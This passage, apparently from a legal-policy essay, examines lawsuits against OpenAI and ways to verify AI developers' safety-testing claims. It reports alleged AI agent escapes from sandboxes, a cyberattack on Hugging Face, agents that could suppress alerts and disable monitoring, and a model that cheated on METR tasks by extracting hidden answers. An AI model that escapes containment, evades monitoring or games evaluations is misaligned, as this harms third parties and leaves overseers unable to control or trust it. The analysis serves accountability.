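How OpenAI learned of the attack is better evidence. According to the complaint, the company says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This is hard to reconcile with constant oversight, because someone watching constantly should have known before the victim did. OpenAI could answer that it monitored the agents but missed the attack. That answer might work if the company had promised only to monitor them, but not if it had promised to notice an attack like this.

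The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warnings in the weeks before the attack. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports allegations that in May and June the agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software, and made roughly 17,000 edits to a wiki. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. That admission may be the state's best evidence, because without it the state would have to infer from an escape that the monitoring was poor.

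OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it wasn't supposed to reach.

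The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty losses of control in 100 tests would clearly contradict a claim of strict control, but 80 in 10 million might be consistent with fairly good controls.

The figure of more than 80 incidents is also higher than the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly, NPR reports. On 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If OpenAI already knew of dozens more incidents that the framework covered but had not disclosed them, that promise could have been misleading. The state would need to find out what OpenAI knew at the time and whether its staff had finished reviewing their records.

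The state's complaint that OpenAI removed safeguards during its experiments seems weaker. In August a group of attorneys general had made a similar point in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's statement that it ran the July test "without production classifiers", the filters that stop a released model from doing dangerous work. But testers often have a good reason to turn these filters off, because a filtered model may not reveal what it can do. Turning them off would make OpenAI's assurances misleading only if the company had led people to think they stayed on. If courts treated the removal of safeguards as deceptive in itself, developers might test only filtered models and learn less about the danger.

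Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Associated Press reports that the complaint cites an October disclosure in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cites OpenAI's later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures were useful to the public, but other developers may conclude that they should publish less. Bonta could reply that the problem is OpenAI's earlier reassurance, and that a developer that had always described its monitoring accurately could disclose its failures without risking a deception claim. Such a developer could still face a nuisance claim.

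### If nobody had attacked Hugging Face

If the agents had never escaped and Bonta had sued anyway, he would have had little chance of winning the nuisance claim. A judge can stop a nuisance before it does any damage, but the state would have had to show that serious harm was likely, and OpenAI could have pointed to a clean record. The state would also have had no basis for its allegation that OpenAI's agents accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

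Part of the deception claim could have survived. If OpenAI said it constantly supervised its experiments when it didn't, the statement was false even if no agent ever exploited the lack of supervision. The state could have proved this with monitoring logs and staff emails.

The assurance about secure sandboxes would have been harder to challenge before any model escaped. The state would have needed an expert who could find the flaw in the sandboxes, or an internal warning about it. California law lets the attorney general demand the evidence behind some advertising claims, so Bonta could have asked OpenAI how it knew its sandboxes were secure. But OpenAI could have replied that a technical report isn't an advertisement.

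In practice, Bonta probably wouldn't have sued without the attack. He announced his investigation two months after it, in September, and OpenAI probably wouldn't otherwise have told his office about the 80 losses of control. He says he got very little even with a subpoena. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint's description of OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, an official with only a suspicion and no public disaster to investigate would have struggled even more to get information.

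OpenAI could also argue that the assurances didn't matter to its customers. Somebody who pays for ChatGPT to help with emails is in no more danger from an escaped research model than anybody else, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't happen because Hugging Face believed OpenAI's claims. The state has a good answer, because it alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. A business that trusts OpenAI with confidential data would have a direct interest in whether OpenAI could control its agents.

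The California Supreme Court's decision in *Kasky v. Nike*, another case under the UCL, should also help the case against OpenAI. A trial judge in San Francisco has to follow it, and OpenAI's statements about its testing, like Nike's statements about its factories, are claims about the company's own operations. OpenAI's best response would be that it wrote some of its statements for researchers rather than customers.

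Plaintiffs can also use the UCL against developers that talk openly about danger. Four days before Bonta sued, four non-profit groups brought a private case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says the companies "have been frank" about the risks, and quotes executives' warnings of catastrophe as a reason to stop the companies. A cautious lawyer who read both complaints might advise a developer to avoid both reassurances and warnings.

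### Why the case doesn't rest on SB 53

The title page of Bonta's complaint cites the UCL and the state's nuisance law but not SB 53, and Bonta didn't bring a separate claim for SB 53's penalties. A violation of SB 53 could still support the UCL claim, because the UCL lets the state treat a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" business practice.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and breaking its own internal policies, which seems very similar to what SB 53 forbids.

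The most likely reason Bonta didn't rely on SB 53 is that the facts don't fit it well. The Hugging Face attack reportedly fell outside its disclosure and enforcement rules, and a break-in at a hosting company is far less serious than what the law defines as a catastrophe. Bonta could have argued that OpenAI's statements about sandboxes concerned the risk of something much worse. But he would have had to prove that connection, and OpenAI could have used the law's good-faith defence.

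SB 53 also took effect only in January 2026, so it doesn't cover earlier assurances, while the UCL can cover conduct going back four years. Both laws provide for penalties, but the UCL also lets a court order the company to change its practices and return money.

Bonta may also have wanted a simpler case. To prove that OpenAI broke its SB 53 framework, he would have had to decide which of the company's two frameworks applied and what its ambiguous sentences required. Judges are more used to deciding whether a company deceived the public. But a victory for California might not settle much about SB 53, leaving developers to guess how courts will interpret it.

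### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, about seven weeks before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and adds a nuisance claim, as California's does.

Most of the harm described in Florida's lawsuit happened to ChatGPT's users or to people they hurt. The state alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and got children addicted. These claims resemble those in an ordinary injury lawsuit, and causation would be difficult to prove for many of them. Florida also wants damages on behalf of its people, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The state would have to link those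 damages to actual losses.

Florida's separate deception claim concerns how OpenAI advertised a finished product. The state objects that the company told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. It also objects to advertisements that showed the chatbot helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business but did not mention that it makes mistakes.

Florida could bring this part of the case even if ChatGPT had never hurt anyone. Under the state's consumer-protection law, courts give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5, so a Florida court would probably apply much the same test for deception. The evidence would also be easy to get. An investigator could open an account as a 14-year-old and see whether the protections for teenagers worked, or ask ChatGPT 1,000 questions about crops and count the wrong answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can run a similar check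 on how closely its staff watch an experiment.

Some of Florida's evidence on reliability isn't very strong. The complaint cites a study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. But the study covered several companies' chatbots, and a model that makes mistakes about the news may be more accurate on questions about tractors. OpenAI can also point out that ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes. Florida would probably reply that customers see this warning only after the advertisement has attracted them.

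This part of the suit has little to do with tests for catastrophic risk. But Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, which would matter for any claim that the company believed its own reassurances.

### The eight states

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. Mint reports that they accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. They say that ChatGPT could reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage unhealthy relationships, and that OpenAI collected children's personal information without adequate safeguards. The Associated Press article *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) adds that the states allege that the chatbot coached people to kill themselves or others.

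The states want civil penalties and orders to stop OpenAI from making misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety. Some also want OpenAI to delete children's data. The states mention wrongful-death suits by users' families, but a state can show that an advertisement was misleading without proving that ChatGPT caused any of those deaths. The deaths would still help the state persuade a judge that the advertisement concerned something important.

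These suits focus heavily on users, which is a little surprising because a coalition of states led by Iowa wrote to OpenAI in August about the Hugging Face attack. Forkast's list of the coalition's members includes Florida and six of the eight states that sued in October. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition said OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection laws and told it to preserve records about its testing procedures. In the October suits, however, the cybersecurity incidents are only part of a broader complaint about how the company manages risk.

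The states may have chosen the easier case. Consumer-protection law has always covered people like a parent who saw an advertisement and let her son use ChatGPT. It is much harder to explain how a customer in Iowa was misled about a sandbox in California.

### Which statements are firm enough?

A court will probably excuse some of the statements in these suits as puffery or honest opinion. The table gives a rough assessment. The California entries are based on the state's summary, so the original wording could be firmer or vaguer.

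| Alleged statement | Suit | How a court might see it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ran experiments with "constant oversight" | California | Fact, which monitoring records could disprove |
| Its sandboxes were secure enough to contain the models | California | Fact if OpenAI stated it flatly, opinion if it wrote "we believe" |
| It used "appropriate safeguards" | California | Mostly opinion, unless OpenAI named the safeguards |
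| Safety is "core to our mission" | Florida | Puffery |
| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | Florida and the eight states | Borderline, but firmer if OpenAI described particular protections |
| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on certain data-science tasks | Florida | Fact, which the test results could disprove |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Florida | Mostly puffery |

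The statement about data science looks most like a test result, and a court could judge it without knowing whether anyone was hurt. But it concerns the product's performance, not its safety. California's allegation about constant oversight is the best test of whether courts will punish false claims about safety work.

A court could rule either way on the phrase "safe for teenagers." OpenAI could call it general reassurance, since nobody takes "safe" to mean that a product can never hurt anyone. But parents rely on such claims when they decide what their children may use, and courts may be less willing to excuse vague praise when a child's safety is involved.

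### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI has so far replied with public statements rather than legal arguments. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that California had singled the company out over an industry-wide problem. He also told CBS News that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misbehaviour (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Mint reports that Pusateri responded to the October suits by saying that no system is perfect, and that OpenAI had introduced protections for young users and would keep improving them.

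Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar trouble. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both found that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. This might help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, since it suggests that even a careful company would have difficulty containing these models. It helps much less against the deception claim, because if every lab struggles to contain its models, a lab has reason not to tell the public that its own are under strict control.

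OpenAI's efforts since July may persuade a judge that a sweeping injunction is unnecessary. They don't make its earlier statements true.

OpenAI could also argue federal preemption, under which federal law overrides state law where Congress says so or where the two conflict. OpenAI hasn't raised this argument in its public replies. It looks weak against a claim of ordinary deception, because federal and state consumer-protection laws have long operated together. For example, the FTC sued Hims and Hers alongside California and Utah this year. The agreement on responsible AI development that major developers signed with the White House is also unlikely to help OpenAI, because it isn't binding.

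Congress could change this by barring states from regulating AI. Lawmakers considered such proposals in 2025, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) records Bonta's opposition to one that supporters wanted to attach to a defence bill. A ban would threaten SB 53 more than the UCL, which applies to businesses generally. That may be another reason Bonta relied on the older law. OpenAI would have a better argument against the order he wants on how it develops and tests its models, because one state judge would be making decisions that affected AI development across the country.

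Florida seems to have anticipated a fight over which court should hear its case. Its complaint says it relies only on Florida law and disclaims any federal claim. A defendant can usually move a case to federal court if the plaintiff makes a federal claim, but a defence that federal law preempts the state claims generally isn't enough.

California's case had produced no reported ruling, motion or settlement by 23 November, when The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered a newsletter in which Bonta defended the suit. Apparently no court had ruled on whether OpenAI deceived anyone in Florida's case or the eight states' cases either. OpenAI will probably begin by asking the California judge to dismiss the case. The judge would then have to assume the state's allegations are true and decide whether the assurances were specific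 enough to mislead anyone, much as Engelmayer did with SolarWinds' statements about passwords.

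## Proving a statement false before an accident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials knew what had happened and roughly when, so they knew what to ask the company. But if a developer's system card reports a biological-weapons test that nobody ran, and nothing goes wrong, outsiders have no more reason to doubt that line than the hundreds around it, and somebody has to find where the developer's account differs from what its staff did.

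The chance of proving a statement false before an accident largely determines q, the probability in the earlier model that a false claim leads to a penalty, and therefore how large the penalty must be.

### Repeating the test

The most direct check is to run the test again, as independent testers did with Workado's AI detector. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to repeat because customers get a model with filters that block dangerous requests. The developer may have tested the model without those filters, and may have changed it since.

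Good access doesn't always solve the problem. To evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of the model and its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

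| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The second interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work, partly because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It also thought the prompts and the exact wording of a task could affect how often a model cheats, so another group repeating the test might see a different amount of cheating.

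Suppose a developer published a figure of 11 hours and a regulator's expert got 270 hours from the same data. The regulator could argue that the developer should have explained its scoring, but it would struggle to prove that 11 was false. If the developer put the low figure in a safety document and the high one in a presentation to investors, the contradiction would be better evidence than another test.

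METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside evaluator's conclusion can therefore depend on the developer's own figures, and may be wrong if those figures are false.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and didn't change any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An evaluator with a contract like this might discover that a statement is false and be unable to publish the finding.

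### Checking the records

It is usually easier to compare the developer's public claims with its internal records. If a system card reports that testers asked the released model 500 questions in March, the developer should have a log with 500 answers, a date in March and the name of the released version. An investigator can check this without knowing any biology.

The developer could record a cryptographic hash of the model it tested, which is a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor could later compute the hash of the released model and check whether the two match. The hash wouldn't cover filters or instructions that the developer added around the model, so the developer would have to record those too.

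However, the developer controls the records and may not keep them. According to AGORA's copy of the law, SB 53's rule on keeping redacted passages doesn't cover test logs. If a developer deleted its logs after three months, there might be little left to compare with the card. The missing logs would hurt the developer in an FTC case about substantiation, but in a securities fraud case the SEC would have to prove the falsehood some other way.

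Regulators can subpoena records, as the FTC has done with Anthropic and OpenAI, but a subpoena doesn't guarantee useful answers. California, for example, complained about how little it got from OpenAI. A subpoena works best when officials know which records exist. A demand for all documents about safety testing could produce a million pages or a long argument about the burden of complying, whereas a demand for the log of the biology test on 3 March should produce one file. Officials will probably know to ask for that file only if an employee has told them about it.

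### Paying people to report fraud

If ten employees know that a test never took place, and each independently has a 3% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one of them does is about 26%. If only two people know, it is about 6%. Colleagues don't really decide independently, since they may all be loyal to the company and own shares in it, but a lie is still riskier when more people have to keep quiet about it, and a reward for reporting it adds to the risk.

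The federal False Claims Act is the most complete working example of such a reward. It punishes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment from the federal government or causes someone else to make one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. The defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, and a whistleblower can receive up to 30% of the proceeds, according to National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026).

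The whistleblower can start the lawsuit herself, known as a *qui tam* suit. She files it in secret and gives it only to the government, which has at least 60 days to investigate. The government can then take over the case or let her pursue it alone on its behalf. Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 such suits in fiscal year 2025.

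Two settlements from 2025 resemble a case over a false safety test. Illumina makes machines that read DNA. The government alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company sold federal agencies machines with insecure software and falsely claimed that the software met recognised security standards. Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* does not mention any breach of the machines. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who had brought the suit, received $1.9 million, about 19% of the settlement.

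The other case is even closer, because it involved a reported score. Defence contractors had to assess their own cybersecurity, and the government alleged that submitting a score was a condition of Georgia Tech's contracts. In December 2020 the university and its research corporation submitted a score of 98 for the whole campus. The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* describes the allegation that no campus-wide computer system existed, and that the score was for a "fictitious" environment rather than any system that would handle the protected defence information. A developer would do something similar if it reported a safety score for a version of its model that it never intended to release.

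Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team brought that suit in 2022 and received $201,250, or 23% of the settlement. Georgia Tech denied the allegations and admitted no liability, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025). Illumina's settlement didn't determine liability either. The lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski (2025) argue in *Government Contractors Face Rising Risk* that the Georgia Tech case shows the government can bring such a claim without a data breach. The amount paid may be less of a warning, since Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) describes the settlement as far smaller than expected.

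### When the Act could reach an AI developer

The False Claims Act could apply if a developer sold a model to a federal agency and lied about its safety tests to get the contract or the payment. It could also apply if the developer sold through a contractor and its lie caused the contractor to submit a false claim. A false system card that no government buyer relied on wouldn't be enough.

The lie must also be material to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government regularly pays despite knowing that a requirement hasn't been met, this is strong evidence that the requirement isn't material. An agency that wants to rely on the Act should therefore put the weapons test in the contract and stop paying if it learns that nobody ran it.

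The damages depend on what the agency lost by paying for the model. Suppose it paid $20 million and a court decided that the untested model was worthless to the agency. Triple damages would be $60 million, and a whistleblower with a 20% share would get $12 million. If the agency still got $18 million worth of use from the model, triple damages would be only $6 million. If the developer had charged the agency $1 to use its chatbot, triple damages would be at most $3, and the developer would owe little beyond the penalties for each false claim.

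The Act covers only part of a developer's business, but a suit under it could expose a lie told to the public. An engineer who knows that a test never happened might sue over one federal contract and give the government evidence that the same claim in the public system card is false.

### A whistleblower's suit over a clinical trial

A recent case about vaccine testing shows how such a suit can fail. In September 2020 Ventavia, which ran three of the sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, hired Brook Jackson to help manage them. She repeatedly reported that staff weren't following the trial's rules and recommended that Ventavia stop enrolling patients until it fixed the problems. After about two weeks she contacted the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the same day.

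Jackson sued under the False Claims Act, alleging among other things that Pfizer had given the regulator fabricated or manipulated data. The government at first declined to take over the suit but later intervened to end it, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for documents. On 13 November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, Judge Don Willett (2026) explained that the claims belong to the government even when a whistleblower brings the suit.

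The decision doesn't establish whether Jackson was right about the data. It does mean that a suit over false statements about AI safety testing depends partly on whether the administration wants the suit to continue. Officials might have good reasons to stop a weak case that would expose military secrets. They might also want to protect a developer that the government relies on.

The court rejected Jackson's separate claim that Ventavia had fired her in retaliation, even though it found the timing "suspicious". Sheppard's *Fifth Circuit* (2026) explains that she hadn't alleged that her complaints connected the broken trial rules to fraud against the government, or that Ventavia knew she was trying to expose such fraud. The Act might therefore not protect an employee who tells her manager "we tested the wrong version". Her position would be stronger if she added that the company was about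 to send the result to a federal agency to win a contract, but few engineers would think to add this.

### The constitutional challenge

Defendants have also argued that Congress can't let private citizens sue on the government's behalf. In 2024 a federal trial judge in Florida agreed. She held that whistleblowers who bring these suits act as federal officers, and that the Constitution requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint such officers.

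A federal appeals court rejected this reasoning on 1 September 2026 in the *Zafirov* case. It held that a whistleblower isn't an officer because her role is personal and ends with her case. But it sent the case back to the trial judge to consider two other arguments. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* identifies their basis as the Vesting Clause, which gives executive power to the president, and the Take Care Clause, which makes the president responsible for carrying out the laws. Both arguments concern whether a private person can enforce federal law without enough presidential control.

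Whistleblower suits remain legal for now, but challenges to them continue. Dinsmore notes that three Supreme Court justices said in 2023 that there were "substantial arguments" against the suits, though the Court declined to take up the issue in May 2026. Another appeals court heard a similar challenge in March, then sent the parties to mediation. The court that decided Jackson's case has another challenge pending, and two of its judges have questioned its 2001 decision in favour of such suits. *Suing the Government in the Government's Name* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site, reports that Willett added his own doubts in a separate opinion in Jackson's case.

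The government's power to shut down a case, which hurt Jackson, may help save these suits because it gives the president some control over them. If the Supreme Court struck them down anyway, the Justice Department could still sue over false claims itself, but a whistleblower could no longer continue alone when officials weren't interested.

### Other rewards and protections

The SEC also pays whistleblowers, although they can't sue on its behalf. If someone voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, it pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Employees of private companies can qualify, and they can stay anonymous at first by reporting through a lawyer.

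The threshold excludes many small cases. None of the SEC's settlements with Delphia, Global Predictions, Presto and GenesisAI's founder would have earned a whistleblower an award. A penalty the size of Boeing's $200 million would bring an award of between $20 million and $60 million, a serious incentive to talk. The incentive is therefore weakest at small developers, to which the argument about limited assets applies most.

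SB 53 protects whistleblowers in California but doesn't pay them. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law's disclosure rules. A covered employee who reported a false test result could therefore be protected even if the model posed no danger, and wouldn't need to mention fraud against the government as Jackson did.

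If the developer fires her, she only has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can also ask a court for a quick order protecting her while the case continues, and the developer may have to pay her legal fees if she wins.

Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally, send them monthly updates and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with a director accused in it. Internal reporting could lead a developer to correct an honest mistake before anyone outside noticed it, while a reward for suing might not.

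But SB 53's special protections cover only employees in certain jobs, and they don't cover telling a journalist. A saleswoman who notices that a brochure contradicts the system card would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The staff of an outside evaluator aren't covered either, because they don't work for the developer. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), while Illinois requires an anonymous channel much like California's.

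Even if SB 53 paid an employee 20% of the penalty, she could get at most $200,000 for one violation, less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

### Auditors who look without a tip

An auditor can examine a developer's records without waiting for an accident or a whistleblower. Illinois is the first American state to require such audits of the largest AI developers. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires an annual independent audit from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit must cover the developer's compliance with the law and the internal controls meant to ensure it.

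According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the law. The auditor could therefore read passages redacted from the public system card. Test logs probably count as reasonably necessary too, since the developer must publish its test results. The auditor would have a weaker argument for running new tests on an unfiltered model, because its job is to check compliance.

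Illinois also tries to keep the auditor independent. Apart from the fee, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

An audit will catch a false claim only if the auditor checks that claim. Suppose a system card contains 100 factual claims about tests and the auditor picks 20 at random. If one claim is false, the auditor has a 20% chance of checking it. If three are false, the chance of checking at least one of them is about 49%. The auditor would do better to start with the claims that matter most, such as whether anyone ran the weapons test. An annual audit may also come too late, since a developer could publish a false card in February and face no audit until the following January.

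The public will learn less than the auditor. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the report within 30 days of receiving it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". An auditor might decide that it had despite one false sentence about a biology test.

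State officials might not see the details either. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see unredacted audit reports. However, the developer must keep each full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so an official who becomes suspicious can at least subpoena a document that she knows exists.

California and New York don't require independent audits. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. The register could help developers find competent auditors or avoid dishonest ones, but it wouldn't require them to hire one. Legislators from both parties have released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which independent audits are being considered, according to DLA Piper.

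### What is cheap to check

The cost of disproving a claim depends mostly on whether an honest developer would have a record of it.

| Claim | Evidence that could disprove it | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test | No logs or invoices, and staff who say it never happened | Low |
| It ran the test before release | Dates in the logs | Low |
| It tested the released version | Version names or hashes | Low |
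| The model answered 12% of the questions correctly | The saved answers | Low if the marking rules are clear |
| The testers tried hard to draw out dangerous abilities | Their prompts, their hours and an expert's opinion | High, because experts may disagree |
| The risk of a catastrophe is low | No direct evidence before a catastrophe | Probably impossible |

A dishonest developer could forge the logs, but that would take more work and perhaps involve more people who might talk. If anyone discovered the forgery, scienter would also be much easier to prove. Most careless errors, such as copying a result from the previous model's card, should be easy to find once someone has the records.

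The claim about low risk, by contrast, can't be settled even with perfect records. If a developer had released 20 equally dangerous models without a catastrophe, an observer could be 95% confident only that the risk was below about 14% per release. The observer couldn't use that record to distinguish the 1 in 1,000 risk in the worked example from zero. Tests of what a model can do are more informative, but somebody still has to guess how many people would misuse it and whether they would succeed.

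A regulator that reads "we believe the risk is low" should ask which tests the developer relied on, when it ran them, and on which version of the model.

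## Whether the penalties are large enough, for developers and for outside evaluators

A penalty deters a lie about a safety test if it exceeds the developer's gain from the lie divided by the chance of getting caught. The developer's revenue alone doesn't determine how large that penalty has to be, even when the fine is small by comparison. OpenAI, for example, took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $4.5 million an hour. At that rate, it takes 13 minutes to bring in enough to cover California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

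In the earlier example, skipping a $20 million test and lying about it gained the developer $15 million, so the penalty had to be at least $60 million if regulators caught one in four such lies. These figures are invented, but they give a rough scale for judging the real penalties. The table's last column shows how often regulators would have to catch the lie for each penalty to cancel the $15 million gain.

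| Penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI needs to take in that much | Compared with $60 million | How often regulators must catch the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order for a first deception | Usually $0 | None | 0% | Always too small |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, one violation | Up to $2,500 | 2 seconds | 0.004% | Always too small |
| Delphia's settlement with the SEC | $225,000 | 3 minutes | 0.4% | Always too small |
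| SB 53, one violation | Up to $1 million | 13 minutes | 1.7% | Always too small |
| New York's RAISE Act, one repeat violation | Up to $3 million | 40 minutes | 5% | Always too small |
| Boeing's settlement with the SEC | $200 million | 44 hours | 3.3 times | 7.5% of the time |
| Johnson & Johnson's penalty in California | $302 million | 67 hours | 5 times | 5% of the time |
| EU AI Act, 3% of a $40 billion turnover | Up to $1.2 billion | 11 days | 20 times | 1.25% of the time |

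A developer that expected to pay $1 million every time it lied would still be $14 million better off lying. Even the $10 million maximum in an earlier version of SB 53 would have been too small.

The two American penalties that are large enough, Boeing's and Johnson & Johnson's, followed serious injuries or deaths. Settlements over false test claims that hadn't injured anyone, such as Illumina's $9.8 million, have been much smaller.

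Boeing's settlement was also unusually large for the SEC. In the fiscal year that ended in September, the SEC (2026) obtained orders for civil penalties totaling $343 million, or about $1.5 million for each of its 235 standalone actions. It also obtained $752 million in disgorgement and interest, but it would struggle to trace much of a developer's funding to one false test result.

The European maximum looks adequate for a company of OpenAI's size, but 3% of turnover reaches $60 million only when turnover reaches $2 billion. For companies with turnover below about €500 million, the maximum is a flat €15 million, which could frighten a start-up but is still well short of $60 million.

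### How $2,500 becomes $302 million

The $2,500 penalty in California's suit against OpenAI applies to each violation, but the Unfair Competition Law doesn't define a violation, so judges decide case by case what counts as one. The most useful guide is *The People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California Court of Appeal decision about misleading claims for medical implants.

Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, made a plastic mesh that surgeons implanted in women to treat incontinence and prolapsed organs. The company's instructions and brochures omitted or played down risks it knew about, including lasting pain that might continue even after the mesh was removed. After a nine-week trial without a jury, the judge found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of a separate law against false advertising. He imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each violation, half the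 maximum, for a total of nearly $344 million.

The judge reached these numbers by counting every misleading set of instructions and every marketing communication as a violation. Ethicon wanted him to count days instead, or to base the number on how many women had needed another operation. Counting one violation of each law per day would have cut the penalty to less than $10 million.

An older case shows why courts don't simply count everyone who might have seen a statement. An estate agent placed a misleading advertisement in several newspapers. Counting every copy of the *Los Angeles Times* alone could have led to a penalty above $2.5 billion under each law, which the court thought would violate the constitutional right to due process. The court suggested counting at least one violation per publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it. Later courts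 counted every letter in a mailing campaign, or a percentage of a newspaper's circulation. The appeals court accepted the high count against Ethicon because the company had aimed its material at doctors and likely patients rather than the general public.

A system card is a single file on a website, so a court could count a false sentence in it as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $2,500. If the court instead counted one violation for each of 5,000 readers in California, the maximum would be $12.5 million. Counted the same way, the maximum would be $100 million if the developer had emailed the sentence to 40,000 business customers there, and $2.5 billion if a million Californians had read it in a launch announcement, though a court would probably find $2.5 billion excessive. At the maximum rate, the state needs 24,000 violations to reach $60 million.

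In the OpenAI case, the state has asked for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. IBTimes UK reports that the suit names two OpenAI entities and could add others. If both had to pay, 12,000 violations would be enough. But the suit contains no separate claim under the false advertising law, which accounted for 44% of the violations at the Johnson & Johnson trial.

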